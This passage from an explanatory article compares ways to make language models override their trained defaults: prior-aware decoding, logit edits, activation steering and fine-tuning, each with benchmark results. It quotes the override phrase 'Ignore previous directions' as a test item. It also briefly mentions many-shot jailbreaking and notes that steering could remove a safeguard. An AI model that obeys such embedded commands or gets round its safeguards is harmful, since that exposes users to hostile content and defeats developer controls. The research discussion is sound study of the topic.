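where α sets how much to exaggerate the difference. In the earlier example, the model favoured "Paris" over "London" by 5 nats, and an instruction worth 4 nats left "Paris" ahead by 1. With α at 1, the instruction counts double and "London" wins by 3 nats, or 20 to 1. In general, the method multiplies an instruction's shift by 1 + α.

The justification treats the model's distribution as a blend of two, one that follows the task and one that continues the local pattern:

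p(model) ∝ p(task)^γ × p(pattern)^(1−γ).

If γ were one third, an α of 2 would recover the task distribution exactly. In practice nobody knows γ, the run without the task only approximates the pattern, and a large α magnifies random errors in the logits.

Douglas and colleagues tried the method on eleven models and four tasks. In the first task, the model must repeat a text that contains a command, such as "Ignore previous directions". In the second, it must end a sequence like A, B, A, B with anything except the expected letter. In the third, it must answer a question after two words swap meanings, as in "Swap the meaning of lawful and unlawful. Is fraud lawful?" In the fourth, it must write a changed version of a familiar sequence, such as the alphabet without D. The table gives the average probability of a correct answer with ordinary decoding and with α = 2.

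| Model | Embedded command | Broken pattern | Swapped meanings | Changed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 33% → 42% | 4% → 47% | 57% → 84% | 41% → 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% → 78% | 3% → 35% | 56% → 87% | 48% → 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 81% → 86% | 29% → 24% | 51% → 79% | 53% → 65% |

The method improved results in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. The models are now old, but the size of the gains shows that an instruction's effect can be usable even when it is very small. On the broken patterns, adding the task description changed Llama 2 7B's next-token probabilities by a total variation distance of only 0.05. Magnifying that difference raised the probability of a correct answer from 3% to 25%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which did slightly worse with the method on the same task, the distance was 0.75, so the instruction already had a large effect.

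Prior-aware decoding needs a prompt that separates cleanly into a task and the material it applies to. It also can't correct an instruction that shifts the model's outputs in the wrong direction. For example, GPT-4o already chooses A too often, and magnifying the effect of a 70/30 target would make it choose A even more.

### Rules for individual tokens

A program can also edit the logits directly. If it sets a token's logit to minus infinity before the softmax, the token's probability becomes zero and the model can't produce it. No prompt can guarantee this, but the guarantee covers only that token. The model may still spell a banned word with smaller tokens or different capitalization, and the ban doesn't help it find a good replacement. Blocking "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France could lead the model to name another city. The method is better suited to a habit with a fixed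 form, such as the em dash, or to a task that allows only a few answers.

A milder version adds a fixed number to a token's logit, which some commercial interfaces allow. For a choice between two single-token answers, this can produce the target split exactly. Adding 5.65 to the logit of B, with no target in the prompt, would have given GPT-4o the 70/30 split that it missed when instructed to produce it. The user has to measure the model's own preference first, and again for every new prompt. The addition should apply only at the token where the choice happens, since it would distort the rest of a longer reply.

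### Steering between context and memory

Activation steering requires access to the network itself. A well-studied case is the conflict between what a prompt says and what a model learned in training. Minder and colleagues isolated this conflict by pairing prompts that differed only in whether the model should follow the context or its prior knowledge. Any consistent difference between the model's internal states for the two prompts must come from that choice. According to *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026), Minder and colleagues fine-tuned a model on this task and found a direction in its internal states that also controls the choice in models without the fine-tuning.

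Gupta and Gupta tested how much of training's benefit such a direction can provide. They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B. Before any further training, they computed a steering direction by contrasting cases where the model followed a false statement in the prompt with cases where it gave the answer it had learned. They applied this direction while the model answered 137 questions whose true answers it had learned. The table gives the share of questions on which the model gave the prompt's answer.

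| Method | Answers taken from the prompt |
|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 46.7% |
| Prompt that stresses the context | 55.5% |
| Steering, largest dose that passed all checks | 56.9% |
| Steering, most effective dose | 58.4% |
| Steering plus the prompt | 60.6% |
| DPO | 75.9% |

DPO raised the share by 29.2 points. The most effective steering dose raised it by 11.7 points, 40% of DPO's gain, but changed the model's output probabilities by more than the researchers' limit for side effects. The largest dose that passed their checks achieved 35% of DPO's gain, correcting 10% of the answers and making none worse.

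Steering at the safe dose beat prompting by only two questions out of 137, and adding steering to the prompt gave no statistically significant improvement. These figures are approximate because a program counted an answer whenever the right words appeared in the text. The program's scores agreed only moderately with those of a language model judge, and agreed less for steered outputs, which often mentioned an answer without committing to it.

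When Gupta and Gupta subtracted the original direction from the DPO model, it took 42.5% of its answers from the prompt, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random direction of the same size. Training therefore seems to have strengthened something the model already had. This agrees with the cipher and counting experiments, which suggested that models often contain more than their answers reveal. However, a direction of this kind did not help with counting or acronyms, where the conflict isn't between a stated fact and a remembered one.

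### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning produces the largest changes when it targets the right behaviour. Training a single layer brought Llama 3 8B close to perfect accuracy on ciphers and acronyms. After DPO, Qwen2.5 1.5B took 96% of its answers from the prompt, up from 59%, on questions like those in its training data. The same training added only about 9 points on a different set of conflicting statements.

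Gupta and Gupta's reinforcement learning runs suggest that rewarding good answers to ordinary questions does little to make a model use conflicting context. They tried five versions, most of which used this kind of reward. The basic version clearly improved ordinary answers but raised the use of conflicting context by only about 1 point. Even a version that directly rewarded giving the answer in the prompt had almost no effect. For 61% of the training questions, all the sampled answers received the same reward, so those questions provided no training signal.

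Training can also change more than its designers intend. In the same study, DPO lowered a small Llama model's score on ordinary questions by 9.5 points, and the goblin mentions in OpenAI's models began with a reward for a playful tone. A user can withdraw an instruction or switch off a steering vector, but undoing a change to the weights requires the old weights or more training.

### Who should be able to override a default

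Strong defaults mainly harm people who want something other than what most raters preferred. Dierking and colleagues note that post-training can turn a slight majority among raters into a strong preference in the model. If raters prefer one view to another by 55 to 45, a common type of reward model sets the difference in reward to the log odds of that preference, which is 0.2. If the penalty for departing from the reference model has a strength of 0.05, training shifts the log odds by 0.2 / 0.05, or 4 nats. If the two views were equally likely before training, the preferred one would then appear 98% of the time and the other 2%. If the model is also hard to steer, people who hold the second view can't get it even by asking.

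Strong defaults are useful partly because prompts contain more than requests. Models read web pages, documents and long conversations, and a model that adopted every pattern or command in them would be useless and sometimes dangerous. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, works because enough examples can outweigh a trained refusal. Strong defaults also serve the purpose of post-training, which is to make good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare, and a stable default gives users sensible output when they say little about what they want.

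These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different sources of text. When a user asks a model to repeat a document that contains a command, following the user means ignoring the command. Prior-aware decoding used the same formula to improve both resistance to such commands and obedience to redefinitions, because in both cases it strengthened the intended instruction. A stronger prior makes a model resist a user's legitimate request as much as a stray sentence on a web page.

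The harder disagreement is about what users should be able to change. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using base models, which companies often withhold, where close adaptation to a particular person matters. They also ask whether developers can offer this flexibility while maintaining safety constraints. Steering raises the same problem. In one of Clark's tests, telling a model to be honest had the same effect on its answers as telling it to be dishonest, while the adapter could push them either way. This control is useful for studying a model, but someone can also use it to remove a safeguard.

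Recognition training restored the models' ability to adopt the opposing view on cultural questions without removing their default. That ability would be welcome in a disagreement about family duties, but not if it extended to refusals to help with weapons. Developers therefore have to decide which defaults users may override, and they can't do so from a single measure of steerability.

### Matching the means to the override

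The best method depends on the kind of override and how much access the user has to the model. Anyone can write instructions and examples, while the other methods need some access to the logits, internal vectors or weights. Drawing the outcome with an ordinary program is simpler than any method in the table when the goal is a spread of answers.

| Means | Unlikely answer | New meaning | Break with a habit | Spread of answers |
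|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Often works, better with written steps | Usually works for single words, less evenly for labels | Often works, but slips return in long replies | Poor for separate draws; asking for options with probabilities (verbalized sampling) works better |
| Examples | One can be enough to beat a memorised phrase | Work in larger models, sometimes only in large numbers | Can establish a new pattern, but old replies in the context can also undo an instruction | Help base models more than GPT-4o |
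| Prior-aware decoding | Large gains on changed sequences | Large gains on swapped meanings | Promising where a faint instruction needs strengthening | Unsuitable, since it magnifies overshooting |
| Rules for tokens | Useful only if the wrong token is known beforehand | Can restrict the labels, but can't supply their meaning | Good for fixed symbols | Exact for a few one-token options with known logits |
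| Activation steering | Mostly failed in counting and acronyms | Partly works when the prompt contradicts a known fact | Can shift a persona | Little evidence |
| Fine-tuning | Nearly perfect on some narrow tasks | Partial gains from training on arbitrary labels | Strong effect, with a risk of new habits | Better than prompting, though large errors remain on unfamiliar targets |
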